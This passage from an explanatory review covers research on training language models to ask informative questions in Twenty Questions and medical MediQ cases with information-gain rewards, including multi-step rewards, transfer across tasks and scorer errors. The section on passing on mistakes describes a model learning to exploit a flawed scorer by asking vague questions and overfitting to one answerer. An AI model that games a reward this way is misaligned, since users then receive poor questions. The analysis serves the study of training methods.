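The list of 200 includes twelve kinds of tiger, two of which, Siberian and Amur, are the same animal. It also has both "honey bee" and "honeybee". Since every entry starts with the same probability, tigers start with 6% of the total, and questions that separate one tiger from another score higher than they would in an ordinary game. A developer can correct such a list before training, but this is harder when the model writes a new list at every turn.

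### Rewarding later questions

The reward described so far follows the one-step rule. To encourage planning, Kriz and colleagues also let the model ask one or two more questions and added their gains to the first question's reward, with each further question weighted half as much as the one before.

They first checked the idea on an artificial diagnosis task with 32 diseases and 25 tests. In each game, a hidden setting determines which eight of the tests are useful. Another test reveals the setting but gives no information about the disease, so its one-step reward is zero. A small model trained with the two-step reward learned to run that test first. It could identify the disease in 75.0% of cases after five tests, compared with 30.2% for a model trained with the one-step reward. The researchers trained each version only once.

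The benefit was far smaller in Twenty Questions, where training with the two-step reward raised the information gained over the next three questions by less than 0.02 bits per question. The researchers also had GPT-5 propose four questions at various points in a game and simulated what followed. Choosing the question that did best over two turns left 25.8 animals on average, while choosing the one with the best immediate gain left 28.0. Planning helped only a little because few questions about animals are essential later in the game if they provide no information when asked.

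### What carries over to new tasks

Training may teach a model a habit, such as starting with broad questions, or it may make the model better at choosing each question based on the answers so far. A habit can be enough to raise the score on games similar to those used in training, but adapting to the answers should be more useful in unfamiliar ones.

Kriz and colleagues trained one version of Gemma to reason before each question and another to ask directly, using only animals in training. The reasoning version found more targets than the untrained model in every category, including plants, celebrities and countries. The direct version improved on animals but did worse than the untrained model on plants. The direct version evidently learned some things that were specific to animals, while training the reasoning seems to have produced a more general skill.

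Mazzaccara and colleagues found signs that the trained model adapted to answers within their own game. Their lists often contained two categories of four candidates each, and a typical first question asked about one of them. When the answer was no, the untrained model often asked a poor question next, while the trained model moved on to the remaining category.

The games published by Auzina and colleagues are mixed evidence that the bonus leads to better questions. In one, a customer complains of a vibrating car. The model trained only to win spent most of its twenty questions on the make of the car. The model with the bonus worked through the engine's parts and found the cause, a worn engine mount, on the tenth question. That is a better approach, though someone following a fixed checklist could have done the same. In a game of Twenty Questions, the model with the bonus learned that the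 target was an apple, a pear or an orange. Its next four questions were about bananas, grapes, stone fruit and tropical fruit, which that answer had already ruled out. It still found the target, the Honeycrisp apple, within the limit.

A direct test would give a model the same conversation twice, changing only the latest answer from yes to no. A model that is only following a habit would tend to ask the same next question both times.

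Medicine is a harder test of transfer. MediQ consists of multiple-choice medical problems with part of the patient's record missing. A model asks a simulated patient for more information before an answer is chosen. Hartmann and colleagues tested the models they had trained on games about everyday categories, none of them medical. The 7B model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%, and the share of problems where it committed to a wrong answer fell from 36.1% to 33.4%. The 14B model's accuracy stayed at about 54%, and it committed to wrong answers slightly more often. These changes are too small to show that playing Twenty Questions makes a model a better medical interviewer.

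Kriz and colleagues report larger gains, but with a new model rather than the one trained on animals. They trained it on Twenty Questions games about diseases, with 50 diseases from each of three specialties. This model then asked five open questions per MediQ case, and GPT-5 chose the diagnosis from the conversation.

| Cases | Right before training | Right after training |
|---|---|---|
| 95 skin cases, with diagnoses that were not on the training list | 86 | 90 |
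| 92 cases from specialties not used in training | 78 | 83 |

The test isolates the quality of the questions, because the same GPT-5 model made every diagnosis. The improvement was nine patients out of 187. GPT-5's average confidence in the right diagnoses also rose, which supports the result. The questioning model had to adjust to a new format, in which the patient replied with facts from the record instead of yes or no. But it had already practised on diseases, and it could see the four possible diagnoses in each case. The experiment shows transfer from a medical game to medical dialogue, which is a smaller change than going from animals to patients.

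### Passing on mistakes

A reward based on answer probabilities can teach a model the mistakes in those probabilities, but isolated factual errors do little harm. If a question splits 200 animals evenly and the scorer is wrong about four of them, the split becomes 104 to 96 at worst, and the reward falls by about 0.001 bits. Training, unlike a strict consistency filter, only needs the reward to rank questions in roughly the right order.

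Systematic errors matter more. A scorer that treated every vague question as clear would give "Is it big?" a full bit instead of the 0.42 bits in the earlier example. The model would then learn to ask vague questions and would keep asking users such questions after training ended. A gap in the scorer's knowledge can have a similar effect by causing it to score a whole group of useful questions as worthless.

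When the model scores its own questions, as in ASIG, it can't easily learn distinctions it doesn't already make. Training also changes the scorer, so the same question may receive a different reward later. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) avoid this drift by scoring with a frozen copy of the model. For each clarifying question, they compare the probability that the copy assigns to the correct final answer with and without the user's reply. However, any errors in the copy's scoring persist throughout training.

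Kriz and colleagues' results suggest that a better scorer helps. When they trained Gemma with ASIG's information reward but not the reward for winning, it improved only if it also reasoned during the test. Training it to ask directly, using GPT-5's probabilities and the fixed list, improved its play on animals. The two versions differed in both the list and the scorer, so either could explain the result.

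Even strong scorers can differ in which questions they treat as clear and how they answer them. GPT-5 played the original training games and supplied the answer probabilities, and in the medical test it played both the patient and the doctor who made the diagnosis. A model trained this way may learn questions that work especially well with GPT-5. Auzina and colleagues tested for this kind of dependence by changing the answerer after training. The larger model found 36% of targets with the answerer from training, 31% with a bigger Qwen model and 38% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Its success didn't depend on one particular answerer, though all three were language models.
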